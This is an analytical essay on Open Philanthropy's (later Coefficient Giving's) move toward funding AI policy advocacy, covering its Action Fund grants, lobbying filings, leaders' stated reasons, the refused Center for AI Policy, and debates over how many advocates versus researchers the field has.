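AI's share of the Action Fund's grants is another sign of how far the funder had moved. The Action Fund's return for 2024 itemises 29 grants worth $16,815,139. Seven were for AI or went to groups that work on AI safety:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, $2,948,728;
- GovAI's US organisation, $400,000;
- Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, $180,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp;
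- Players Philanthropy Fund, $110,000 for research on AI policy in the European Union and Latin America;
- Future Tech Insights, $100,000 to improve public understanding of AI safety;
- Ashgro, $31,495 for building an AI safety community;
- Virtue AI, $30,000 for prizes at a 2024 research competition.

Together they come to $3,800,223:

$3,800,223 ÷ $16,815,139 = 22.6%

ARI received more than three quarters of this money. Without its grant, AI would have accounted for about 6 per cent of the remaining total.

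For 2023, Kindora lists the recipients of 21 of the 38 grants, and those 21 total $34.1 million. Grantable reports that the itemised total fell by 52.9 per cent in 2024, which implies a 2023 total of about $35.7 million, so the 21 grants cover roughly 95 per cent of the money. Four of the 21 grants mention AI in their stated purpose, totalling $1,376,206, or just under 4 per cent of the estimated 2023 total. If every missing grant was also for AI, the share would be about 8 per cent.

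| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI grants | $1,376,206 | $3,800,223 |
| Housing grants | $5,986,941 | $185,073 |
| All itemised grants | About $35.7 million | $16,815,139 |
| AI share | About 4% | 22.6% |
| Housing share | About 17% | 1.1% |

AI's share of the Action Fund's grants rose almost sixfold, but the amount granted for AI rose less than threefold. Much of the increase in share came from a fall in other grants. If the Action Fund had awarded $35.7 million again in 2024, the same AI grants would have made up about 11 per cent of the total.

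The itemised grants also omit much of the Action Fund's giving. Grantable puts its total giving in 2024 at $37.4 million, of which $20.5 million has no named recipients. The fund's 2022 return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Intellispect, suggests that such money may go to individuals and to recipients abroad. That year the Action Fund gave $19 million to US organisations, $5.4 million to individuals in the United States and $17.5 million to recipients abroad. US organisations received 45 per cent of the total, the same share that the itemised grants made up in 2024.

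AI's share of all giving in 2024 could therefore be very different from 22.6 per cent. It was about 10 per cent if none of the $20.5 million went to AI, and about 65 per cent in the very unlikely case that all of it did.

The Action Fund could have afforded more AI advocacy. According to ProPublica, it received $79.3 million in contributions in 2024, the most in any year on record, and ended the year with $7.8 million in net assets, enough for two more grants the size of ARI's. The small amount of AI advocacy in 2024 therefore reflects the funder's choices, or a shortage of suitable groups, more than a shortage of money that could lawfully pay for lobbying.

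### Lobbying in other fields

Open Philanthropy had supported lobbying organisations in other fields for years before it did so in AI. In 2018, shortly before Open Philanthropy approved the first CSET grant, the Action Fund gave $850,000 to California YIMBY, according to the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch. In 2022 it gave $80,000 to another housing group, Abundant Housing LA, for "lawmaker engagement on housing issues".

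Housing was still far ahead of AI in 2023. The Action Fund recorded grants to five housing groups that year:

- California YIMBY, $2,977,361;
- Open New York, $1,966,904;
- Abundant Housing MA in Massachusetts, $595,667;
- Greater Greater Washington, $248,362;
- Futurewise in Washington state, $198,647.

This was more than four times the Action Fund's AI spending that year. The Action Fund records most of a multi-year grant in the first year, so the fall in housing spending in 2024 does not prove that the funder had lost interest in housing. The $185,073 for housing in 2024 included the remaining $55,735 of the grants to California YIMBY and Open New York. Over the two years, housing received $6.2 million and AI received $5.2 million.

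Most of the housing money was general support, so the amount that went to lobbying is as uncertain as it is for ARI. The farm animal welfare grants offer more direct evidence because some of them name a bill, which none of the AI grants does. In 2023 the Action Fund paid Competitive Markets Action $580,000, in two grants, to oppose the EATS Act, a federal bill that would have limited states' power to set standards for farm products from other states. In 2024 it gave the same group $629,000 for advocacy on the farm bill, the large package of agricultural law that Congress renews every few years.

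The Action Fund also paid for campaigns for ballot initiatives, which ask voters to approve a law directly. It gave $3 million to Californians Against Pandemics for one such initiative. Funding advocacy on AI therefore required no new legal structure or general policy on lobbying. The funder became willing to use a method on AI that it already used on other issues.

### The Action Fund's own lobbyists

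The Action Fund also hires lobbyists itself. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, found two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 for work by the Washington firm Kyle House Group. The Action Fund may have spent $220,000, or one report may correct the other.

According to Legis1, neither report names a subject. There is better evidence that the lobbying was about foreign aid than about AI, though the Legis1 article also mentions the funder's AI fellowships and its work on transformative AI, which might suggest otherwise.

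Kyle House Group (2025) reported the same sum, $110,000, in its first-quarter 2025 filing in the official federal register. It described the work as education and advocacy on US foreign assistance, aimed at both houses of Congress and the State Department. Three of the four lobbyists in the 2026 reports also appear in that filing.

Open Philanthropy's own account is consistent with this. Its *Kyle House Group* (2024) describes a $900,000 contract for advice on global aid policy and advocacy for "select aid policy goals" in the United States. Its *Global Aid Policy* lists another contract with the firm, for $930,000 in 2025. Four quarters at $110,000 would total $440,000, less than half of the 2025 contract, which makes sense if the firm also gives advice that doesn't count as lobbying.

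Earlier lobbying reports support this. The bills they listed included the annual spending bills for the State Department and foreign operations, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Before that, the Action Fund had hired a health policy firm, Tarplin, Downs & Young, whose *Lobbying Registration* (2021) gives the subject as pandemic and public health preparedness.

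None of these filings mentions AI. The firm could have added AI to its work in 2026, but there is no evidence that it did. The $110,000 reports therefore do not belong in either count of AI advocacy.

### What the public record omits

Some grants never appear in public lists. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to funders in the field, bases its figures for Coefficient Giving on public grants, and its author does not know the total for the others. Counting the unlisted grants could shift the balance between research and advocacy in either direction.

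Contracts are even harder to trace. Open Philanthropy said in its note on Kyle House Group that it typically does not publish pages for agreements with contractors. The Action Fund's expenses in 2024 exceeded its total giving by about $21 million, and in 2022 it spent $12.9 million on outside services such as consulting and video production. A contract for federal lobbying on AI should still appear in the federal lobbying register, but a contract for public campaigning might not. Work on a state AI bill might not either, because states keep their own registers.

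General support creates uncertainty on both sides of the comparison. ARI may have spent anything from none to all of its $3 million on lobbying. IAPS counts as a research institution, but it could lawfully lobby too. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it had elected the expenditure test and that the Good Ventures grant, about $5,755,000 a year, was its whole budget. It could spend $225,000 on the first $1.5 million of the budget and 5 per cent of the rest:

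$225,000 + 0.05 × $4,255,000 = $437,750 a year

Over two years that is about $875,000, or 7.6 per cent of the grant. If IAPS had lobbied up to this limit and ARI had spent less than 30 per cent of its grant on lobbying, the research grant would have paid for more lobbying than the advocacy grant. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility shows why the two counts measure support for types of organisation and not the amount spent on lobbying.

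Gifts from the other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises may also go uncounted, because a direct payment to an AI advocacy group need not appear in the Action Fund's tax return or in a grant list. The same is true of any personal gift from Moskovitz or Tuna to a 501(c)(4) organisation, which generally does not have to name its donors publicly.

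## What reasons did it give for the change?

Open Philanthropy never announced a turn to advocacy. Its leaders published several accounts of their AI strategy between 2023 and 2026, but they never said in them that the organisation had begun to pay AI lobbying groups, or why. Most of the reasons they gave were for spending more on AI work of every kind. Only two were specific to policy: by 2023 governments had become more willing to act, and the head of the AI governance programme could name laws he thought would help.

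### Twelve policy ideas

In 2020 Muehlhauser said that he could not yet give a fixed list of policy goals. In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that much had changed and that he now tentatively favoured a dozen measures (Muehlhauser 2023).

Eight of the twelve proposals would place new duties or legal liability on companies. Developers would need a licence to build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and an independent auditor would run some of the safety tests. Anyone assembling a large cluster of advanced chips would also need a licence. The other four were government funding for two kinds of research, an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety, and a way to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency.

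Muehlhauser thought the United States generally regulates too much. He made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

He was still unsure which policies would do more good than harm. He warned that any of the twelve measures might turn out to be harmful, and that none had received enough scrutiny. He had also recently changed his mind about government support for the American chip industry. A year earlier he had weakly favoured it, but now he weakly expected it to do net harm, partly because it might bring transformative AI sooner. If he had funded a group to lobby for chip subsidies in 2022, it would have been working against his view by 2023.

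The list is weak evidence of the funder's strategy, because Muehlhauser said the opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares. But he invited readers with useful skills, contacts or money to help develop the ideas or advocate for them, and asked them to fill in a form that he and some colleagues would read. Open Philanthropy then circulated the list in its newsletter, which was the closest it came to a public call for advocates.

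The Action Fund made its first known AI policy grant to a 501(c)(4) organisation, IFP Action, in the same year. The public record doesn't give the month, so the grant may have come before the list.

### Political attention rose, then fell

Open Philanthropy first cited political attention as a reason for the change in its annual review of 2023, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). It chooses causes by their importance, how little attention others give them, and their tractability, meaning how much a donor can achieve. As signs of tractability, Berger pointed to a "raft of legislation", high-level international meetings and new government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Politicians were willing to consider a much wider range of policies than before. The risks of AI were also now often in the news, but few other philanthropists were funding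 work on them.

Berger used these points to argue for more spending on global catastrophic risks, a portfolio that included AI and biosecurity. He also gave a nonpolitical reason: the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to the same causes, had collapsed in late 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

Open Philanthropy assumed that returns to spending in a field are roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of the total adds the same benefit. The value of one more dollar then depends on how much others will spend:

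value of the next dollar ∝ 1 ÷ total spending

Berger estimated that the collapse had cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, so the value of a further dollar had more than doubled. For example, if a donor expected a field to receive $10 billion and now expects $5 billion, the next dollar does twice as much good. The calculation applies to research centres as well as lobbying groups, but it may still help explain the timing of the first advocacy grants, because Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023.

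Berger planned to roughly double spending on these risks over the next few years, if staff could find good enough grants. He estimated that the number of opportunities above the funder's minimum standard had grown by about 50 per cent a year as more people joined the field. That estimate is the closest he came to saying that applicants had become more capable. He did not say how many of the new opportunities were in AI policy or advocacy.

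His summary of the AI programme in 2023 mentioned technical infrastructure, institutions and research projects, but no advocacy. Yet in the same review he credited housing campaigners with new state laws and described grants to build animal advocacy groups around the world. He may have left out AI advocacy because the grants were small. He may also have been cautious, since journalists had begun to ask whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the AI debate. In reply, he stressed that the organisation's grantees disagreed with one another.

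A year later the political argument had weakened. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) saw less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, and much-discussed efforts in the US Senate had produced no meaningful law. An organised lobby against AI safety regulation had also appeared. Berger had not predicted its strength, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overstepping.

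Berger called progress on policy "disappointing" and turned to technical safety research, where he thought money was achieving more. Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical projects worth at least $40 million, and Berger regretted not having expanded this work sooner. He did not publicly cite the new opposition as a reason to fund more lobbying, though he did announce that a director of government relations would soon join the staff.

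### The 2025 essays

In 2025 Berger and Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, published a series of essays on its approach to AI. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* gave the fullest account of what had changed since the early years. AI had advanced quickly, experts agreed more about the worst risks, researchers had begun to observe some of those risks in existing systems, and governments had come to see AI as a matter of international competition.

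The essay also contains the clearest support for binding law in any of these statements. Among the work they found valuable, Berger and Oehlsen listed proposals to require large developers to adopt safety and security practices. They named California's SB 53 and a federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. But they said the funder had paid for "some but not all" of the listed work, without saying which, so it may not have paid for any of the campaign for SB 53.

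They supported regulation but argued that it should be in proportion to the risks, and they were usually sceptical of rules that would do little to prevent the worst outcomes. They also wanted AI safety to keep the support of both US parties.

In October 2025 the funder renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" to show that it was not against the technology. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced the new name and said that staff would not change how they chose grants. It gave three reasons for concentrating on catastrophic risks: markets undersupply protection that benefits everyone, competition discourages companies from spending on safety, and governments and civil society had been slow to respond.

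One can infer a case for advocacy from the first two reasons. If spending more on safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, a law that binds all companies could remove that disadvantage, but the companies may be unwilling to fund a campaign to pass it. People outside the organisation have similarly argued that policy advocacy can change how much companies do about safety, while donations for work the companies already do change little. Open Philanthropy said that companies had weak incentives to invest in safety, but it did not say that it funded advocacy because the companies would not.

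It did become more interested in persuasion. Another post in the series, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), argued that new donors could help build a more effective coalition. In December, the *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* (Klemin, 2025) advertised a job building the "strategic communications capacity" of the AI governance field. Better communications can help a group lobby, but research institutes need them too.

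### From applications to founders

In his March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described a diversified approach, with no single theory of how to make AI go well. He did not discuss AI legislation in the letter. He wrote that people who expected transformative AI soon had predicted AI progress better than he had, and that the organisation's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility of transformative AI soon.

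The letter contains an argument for advocacy, but it is about housing. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics already believed that zoning rules raised the cost of homes, but hardly anyone was organising to change them. So Berger made small grants to new campaign groups. The funder has never claimed similar agreement about which AI laws to seek.

Berger also described a choice between giving more to existing grantees and creating new organisations. Creating one takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but he thought it could be worthwhile later. Some of the funder's best grants were possible only because its staff had first recruited a founder. He saw a danger that a funder taking this approach could start to think it has all the answers and treat its grantees almost like subcontractors.

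The AI governance staff had already begun to look for important gaps in the field, recruit people to fill them and help those people start quickly. They closed their open call for AI governance proposals to make time for this work. They had not received good applications for many of the gaps, so a growing supply of capable applicants cannot explain this change.

Their examples included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more independent auditors, and projects to develop and advocate better ways to monitor the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. The last includes advocacy for a technical practice, but none of the examples was a campaign for a bill.

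By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was searching for founders through a public programme, Project Tailwind. Its president, Oehlsen, said her first reason for spending faster was shorter timelines, and her second was that new donors might soon bring large sums into the field and organisations needed time to grow first. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* invites founders to choose from a list of projects that staff consider urgent, or to propose something better.

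### Is there a shortage of grantmakers?

Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than money does. In a May 2026 appeal for job applicants, its AI teams estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If they hired one fewer person, that money would usually stay unspent for another year.

Giving away $1 billion a year would take about 33 grantmakers if each handled $30 million, or ten if each handled $100 million. The severity of the shortage therefore depends heavily on how large the grants are and how thoroughly staff investigate them.

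The writer Scott Alexander doubted that the money had to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's own standards:

- Palisade Research, Apollo Research and METR, which study dangerous behaviour and abilities in AI systems;
- MATS, which trains AI safety researchers;
- Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

He offered them only as quick examples. Together they would have taken $50 million, about 5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI that year. It had already funded almost all of them, most within the previous year, though perhaps not at the level he had in mind.

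Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor, where he had sometimes worked. It hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants, and they direct millions of dollars largely on common-sense judgements. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that if good grantmaking is too hard for temporary staff, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is probably doing harm and should stop.

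Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still lack money for several reasons. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. It might have a worthwhile use for more money that still fell below the funder's minimum standard. Or it might have found a new use soon after its last grant, and staff could not reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Other organisations were waiting for their grants to be renewed. Alexander might also not have heard about a large grant that staff had just approved.

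Muehlhauser said his own organisation was happy to fund many of the groups the temporary grantmakers chose, though he knew things about some others that made him less optimistic. But he expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and recruiting founders, which takes much more knowledge and time than judging applications.

He answers only part of the objection. Groups that want other donors, or that fall below the standard, would not receive more money even if he hired more people. But the groups waiting for an investigation are the kind Alexander meant, and Coefficient Giving could have funded some of them sooner by investigating them less thoroughly. It chose instead to spend scarce staff time on creating organisations, which it expected to bring a larger return.

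Open Philanthropy later simplified its checks. Oehlsen reported that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Staff approved $10 million for a new institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after their first conversation with its founder. The funder's own procedures had therefore caused part of the shortage, although Oehlsen still called staff time the main limit.

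Staff had been overstretched for years. Between 2019 and 2022, grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each person handled on average at least three and a half times as much money. The shortage of staff time may work against small advocacy groups. If a $3 million grant takes a quarter as much work as a $60 million one, it takes five times as much staff time per dollar.

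### A new head of US AI policy

Muehlhauser's team was responsible for Coefficient Giving's US AI policy work until 2026. That July, Caleb Watney became the organization's first managing director of public policy, overseeing US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports housing, science and economic growth. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser helped recruit Watney to take over the US work. Muehlhauser's team became "AI Governance & International Policy" and may still make some US grants, but the plan is for Watney to take over all of them eventually.

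Watney had co-founded and helped lead the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Its lobbying affiliate, IFP Action, received the Action Fund's early AI policy grant. Coefficient Giving praised the institute for policy changes that would not have happened without it, which suggests that Coefficient Giving wanted someone who could change policy as well as study it.

Watney described the job more modestly. He said philanthropy should help to build institutions that keep "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and supply thoughtful people to weigh their costs and benefits. Those are the aims of policy research, policy development and training. A Washington programme with these aims could fund a lobbying group, but Watney did not promise to campaign for binding legislation or any particular AI law. He planned to hire "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers, but did not say what they would work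 on.

### Do the reasons fit the grants?

This table compares the possible reasons with the advocacy grants of 2023 to 2025.

| Possible reason | Did the funder state it? | Fit with the grants |
|---|---|---|
| More political attention after ChatGPT | Yes, in March 2024 | Fits the start in 2023, but the largest known grant came in 2024, when attention was falling |
| Clearer policy goals | Only Muehlhauser, as his own opinion, in April 2023 | Fits the start and the small sums |
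| Shorter timelines | Yes, from March 2025 | The statements came after the first grants |
| More capable applicants | Partly, for catastrophic risks as a whole, in March 2024 | Possible, but the funder gave no figures for advocacy |
| Companies' unwillingness to pay for rules that bind them | No; others can infer it from remarks on incentives | Doesn't explain why the grants began in 2023 |

Political attention and clearer goals best explain the start of the shift. They explain the $3 million grant to ARI in 2024 less well, though staff may have approved it early in the year, before the political mood changed, or in response to the new opposition. Open Philanthropy has not published an explanation that settles this. Some staff may also have expected transformative AI soon well before the organisation cited short timelines, since Berger admitted that colleagues held this view before he did.

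None of these reasons would lead us to expect advocacy to receive a large share of the funding. Faster AI progress is a reason to spend more on every kind of work, and the biggest increases went to work other than advocacy. The ARI grant equals about 1.8 per cent of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation, to work on technical alignment, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch will receive about 15 times as much a year as ARI did.

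Muehlhauser's caveats may explain the small sums for advocacy better than any of the reasons for growth. In 2023 he warned that nobody had worked out his policy ideas in enough detail for immediate use. A funder that took this warning seriously would first pay people to study and develop the ideas, and Open Philanthropy kept doing so. *GovAI General Support 2024* records another $2.5 million to GovAI in 2024, which raises the known research awards for 2023 and 2024 from $5.4 million to $7.9 million, more than twice the advocacy grants of those years.

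## What did it still not fund, and why?

By April 2025 Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits of advanced AI. Its staff wrote that CAIP did not clear their "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby without a spending cap. This is the best-documented refusal, but a group or a kind of work can be missing from the funder's grants for several reasons:

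- the funder had said that it did not want such work;
- it had supported the group and then stopped;
- it had considered an application and refused it;
- nobody applied, or the grant is unpublished.

A grant list rarely shows which of these happened, so a missing grant does not prove a refusal.

### The open call for AI governance

Until 25 January 2026, anyone could apply to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on six subjects:

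- technical AI governance, such as tests of AI models and ways to track computing power;
- policy development;
- frontier company policy, meaning safety practices that leading AI companies could adopt or that a law could require;
- international governance;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis, such as forecasts of AI progress and studies of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

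A campaign for a named bill fits none of these. Some of the work comes close, such as developing a government policy in detail, encouraging sound drafting of AI laws or trying to improve cooperation between states. Coefficient Giving did not rule out lobbying, however. It promised to consider exceptional proposals on other subjects, and excluded only work without major relevance to catastrophic risks from AI and applications that belonged in one of its other calls.

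Tax law may be part of the reason. Coefficient Giving expected the money to come from Good Ventures or one of more than 20 other donors, and Good Ventures, as a private foundation, cannot earmark a grant for lobbying. The call was also only one route to funding, since the Action Fund could pay an advocacy group directly, as it had paid ARI.

The call favoured established organisations. For research, Coefficient Giving generally preferred applicants who worked at or closely with a think tank or an academic lab. It set a higher standard for general support than for single projects, and expected the recipient's plans to resemble its past successes. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, but would consider a new organisation for one well-defined project. First grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years. A young lobbying group that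 also wanted to write policy, brief journalists and organise volunteers could have run on a grant of that size, but the call was not meant for groups like it.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP was one such group. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its work in a public fundraising appeal in May 2025. It had started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none with political experience. It was a 501(c)(4) organisation and concentrated on Congress because Green-Lowe thought only Congress could both overrule the largest companies and pass lasting rules.

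Its main proposal was a model law, first published in April 2024. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to undergo private audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block the release of a system if it was not satisfied. The model law also included:

- shared liability when several companies or users contribute to a catastrophe, and a right to sue for groups that suffer at least $1 billion in tangible damage;
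- minimum security and customer checks at the largest data centres, and reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter;
- emergency powers over an AI system that is causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

CAIP revised the text in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and government agencies a smaller one.

In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and hosted 20 events, and journalists quoted it in 46 news items. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, according to Green-Lowe, but none of the bills passed. He did not name the offices because that would have broken Washington custom. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of one that would have funded work on customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

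CAIP's 406 meetings show that it was active, but not that it changed many minds. Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. CAIP averaged about 51 meetings a quarter over roughly eight quarters, so his description could fit a small group of important offices, or CAIP's last few months, but not most of Congress's 535 members over the whole period. The accepted edits are better evidence of influence, but outsiders cannot check them.

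CAIP had trouble building a team. Much of the original group left shortly after the first professionals arrived in late 2023. Green-Lowe, whom CAIP had hired as legislative director, then had to manage the organisation, recruit staff and write funding applications as well as bills. CAIP averaged about six full-time positions and reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. People who knew the funders later said CAIP had hired too fast and put some staff in jobs that did not suit them. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early partly for that reason.

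CAIP had raised money easily in 2024, when some donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call. Then its funding fell by more than half. By May 2025 it had about $150,000 in cash, enough for roughly five weeks at its minimum budget of $1.6 million a year. It closed soon afterwards.

### Why did Open Philanthropy refuse it?

Green-Lowe listed Open Philanthropy among eight donors he had approached without success. Its staff had spent several months on the application, so this was a considered refusal.

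In their final email, they praised CAIP's thinking on policy and its contact with policymakers. But they did not think CAIP would achieve enough beyond what would have happened without it. They doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record better than expected but still too weak. They also wrote that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were too few donors to fund them all.

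Green-Lowe wrote in May that none of the eight donors had shared any specific criticism. That was too strong in Open Philanthropy's case, since its staff had named two weaknesses, but they gave no example of either and no standard that CAIP could have tried to meet.

CAIP's legal form was part of the problem. Open Philanthropy said that money for 501(c)(4) organisations was scarce because of their less favourable tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities". Their tax treatment is less favourable, but that doesn't fully explain the lack of funding, since CAIP's annual budget was equal to only about 2 per cent of what the Action Fund received in 2024.

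Open Philanthropy did not say what the sensitivities were. In a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal, someone who worked in government relations said press coverage had linked AI safety groups to their funders and made federal advocacy riskier for well-known donors. Another commenter suspected that donors with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had hurt CAIP. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP, so investing in an AI company doesn't always keep a donor from funding such groups.

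Besides CAIP, Open Philanthropy turned down another advocacy applicant, a senior director at the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) who had more than 15 years of experience in public advocacy and wanted to start a communications project on AI safety. Like CAIP, he did not know what criteria Open Philanthropy had used.

Coefficient Giving's published criteria for the open call were a plausible strategy, track record, judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. But it assessed each application as a whole, without fixed weights for the criteria. Some critics want a scoring system like those US agencies use for homelessness services, where reviewers award points for measurable results such as the number of flats a charity provides. A funder of lobbying could award points for meetings held or bills edited.

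One grantmaker objected that a scoring system would lead groups to aim for higher numbers, for example by holding many meetings with junior staff. Critics reply that reviewers could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule a misleading total if they explained why. With a scoring system, CAIP would have learned more about why it failed. Reviewers would still have had to judge whether its meetings made a good law more likely, which is the hardest part.

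A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, another donor that turned CAIP down, once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms". One micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If CAIP lowered that chance by 0.01 percentage points in a year, for example, it would avert 100 micro-dooms:

$1,600,000 ÷ 100 = $16,000 per micro-doom

A research group that averted 50 on the same budget would be half as good a use of money. But nobody knows how to estimate the 0.01 with confidence, and the manager later decided that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

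### How much do funders neglect advocacy?

Critics often say that AI governance has three or more researchers for every advocate. The figure comes from a 2025 count by CAIP's director, who used job titles on the websites and LinkedIn pages of US groups that supported some form of AI governance. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two categories and left out technical safety researchers, government employees and people who worked on recruitment for the field.

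The result was 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He did not publish the list of people, so outsiders cannot easily check the count. But he described enough of his choices to test how much some of them affect the result.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
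| Count CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Count Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Assume researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half an advocate's effectiveness | About 182 | About 66 | 2.8 |

Every version of the count had more researchers than advocates. But the count covers the whole field, so it is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's own choices. It is also the only count of its kind. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, repeats the same figure without independently confirming it. The essay proposes one advocate for each researcher, or even three. Equal numbers would require about 73 of the 202.5 researchers to become advocates.

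Having more researchers than advocates is not necessarily a mistake. CAIP's director compared researchers to surveyors, arguing that one surveyor is very useful to 1,000 builders, but that if there are only two workers, both should build. The comparison works if everyone already knows which laws to promote and research only helps advocates promote them. But when it's unclear whether a law would do more good than harm, research also helps decide whether advocates should promote it at all, and that work is no less useful when there are few advocates.

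Another common claim is that advocacy receives less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding. It began with a review of published grants, which suggested that under 2 per cent went to direct advocacy, mainly by 501(c)(4) organisations. The reviewer expected the true share to be higher, because some donors do not publish such grants, and put it at between 1 and 15 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. Someone familiar with the funding guessed 2.5 per cent. With total AI safety spending of perhaps $800 million a year, that gives:

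0.025 × $800 million = $20 million

The total was also a guess, from a range of $400 million to $2 billion. At the extremes of both ranges, advocacy could have received from $4 million to $300 million a year. The 3 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

The two claims also use different comparisons. The first puts advocates at about 22 per cent of governance staff, while the second compares advocacy with all AI safety spending, including expensive technical research. A low share of that spending does not show that funders prefer policy research to lobbying.

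According to Open Philanthropy's published figures, its known advocacy grants for 2024 and 2025 come to about $8.2 million, including grants to groups that also do other work. That is 1.6 per cent of the $519 million it reported committing to AI in those years. Both totals may be incomplete.

Critics also blame the background of the people who choose the grants. CAIP's director reviewed the grantmakers at five AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found one with definite expertise in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 0.15 each:

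1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

By a similar method, he counted 19 people with a research background, almost four for each political expert. That ratio depends heavily on the weights. It would fall to 2.2 to one if the borderline cases counted fully as political experts and not at all as researchers, and rise to 15 to one if only definite cases counted on both sides. Few grantmakers seem to have worked in politics, but the count can't show that this made them reject good proposals. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced government relations specialist in April 2025, shortly after it decided against CAIP.

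### Should advocacy face a higher bar?

The case for a high bar is that a poor campaign can make good laws harder to pass, while a poor research paper usually just wastes money. One fear is that lobbying will turn AI safety into a partisan cause. If one party adopts it, the other may oppose it, and a change of government could then undo years of work.

*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a later post in Green-Lowe's series, answers that this is no reason to avoid bipartisan advocacy. CAIP had sought out offices from both parties and rewritten its model law with Republicans in mind. The CeSIA essay goes further and argues that advocates have less to lose because AI policy is already partisan, but a partisan issue can become more partisan. Bipartisan advocacy is the better answer, although it depends on advocates who understand both parties well, and Open Philanthropy doubted CAIP's political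 skill.

A flawed law could also last for decades, because Congress rarely repeals its laws. That was one of CAIP's own reasons for lobbying Congress, since a good law would last too. Supporters of CAIP suggested writing an expiry date into the law or requiring Congress to renew it regularly. Either change would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would give opponents of a good law a regular chance to end it.

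The policy writer Dean Ball makes a version of this objection. According to the CeSIA essay, he takes superintelligence fairly seriously but expects hasty action to produce bad rules that are hard to remove. The essay responds that Ball thinks catastrophe is unlikely, and that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law.

That reply works better against some costs than others. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a law has a 40 per cent chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by a tenth and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth. If the risk is 50 per cent, the average reduction is:

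0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point

If the risk is 5 per cent, the reduction is only 0.1 percentage points. The law's cost to business might be the same in both cases, so a high risk makes that cost easier to justify. But if the law was more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, a higher starting risk would make the law worse. A funder who believes that catastrophe is likely may still not know which laws would help.

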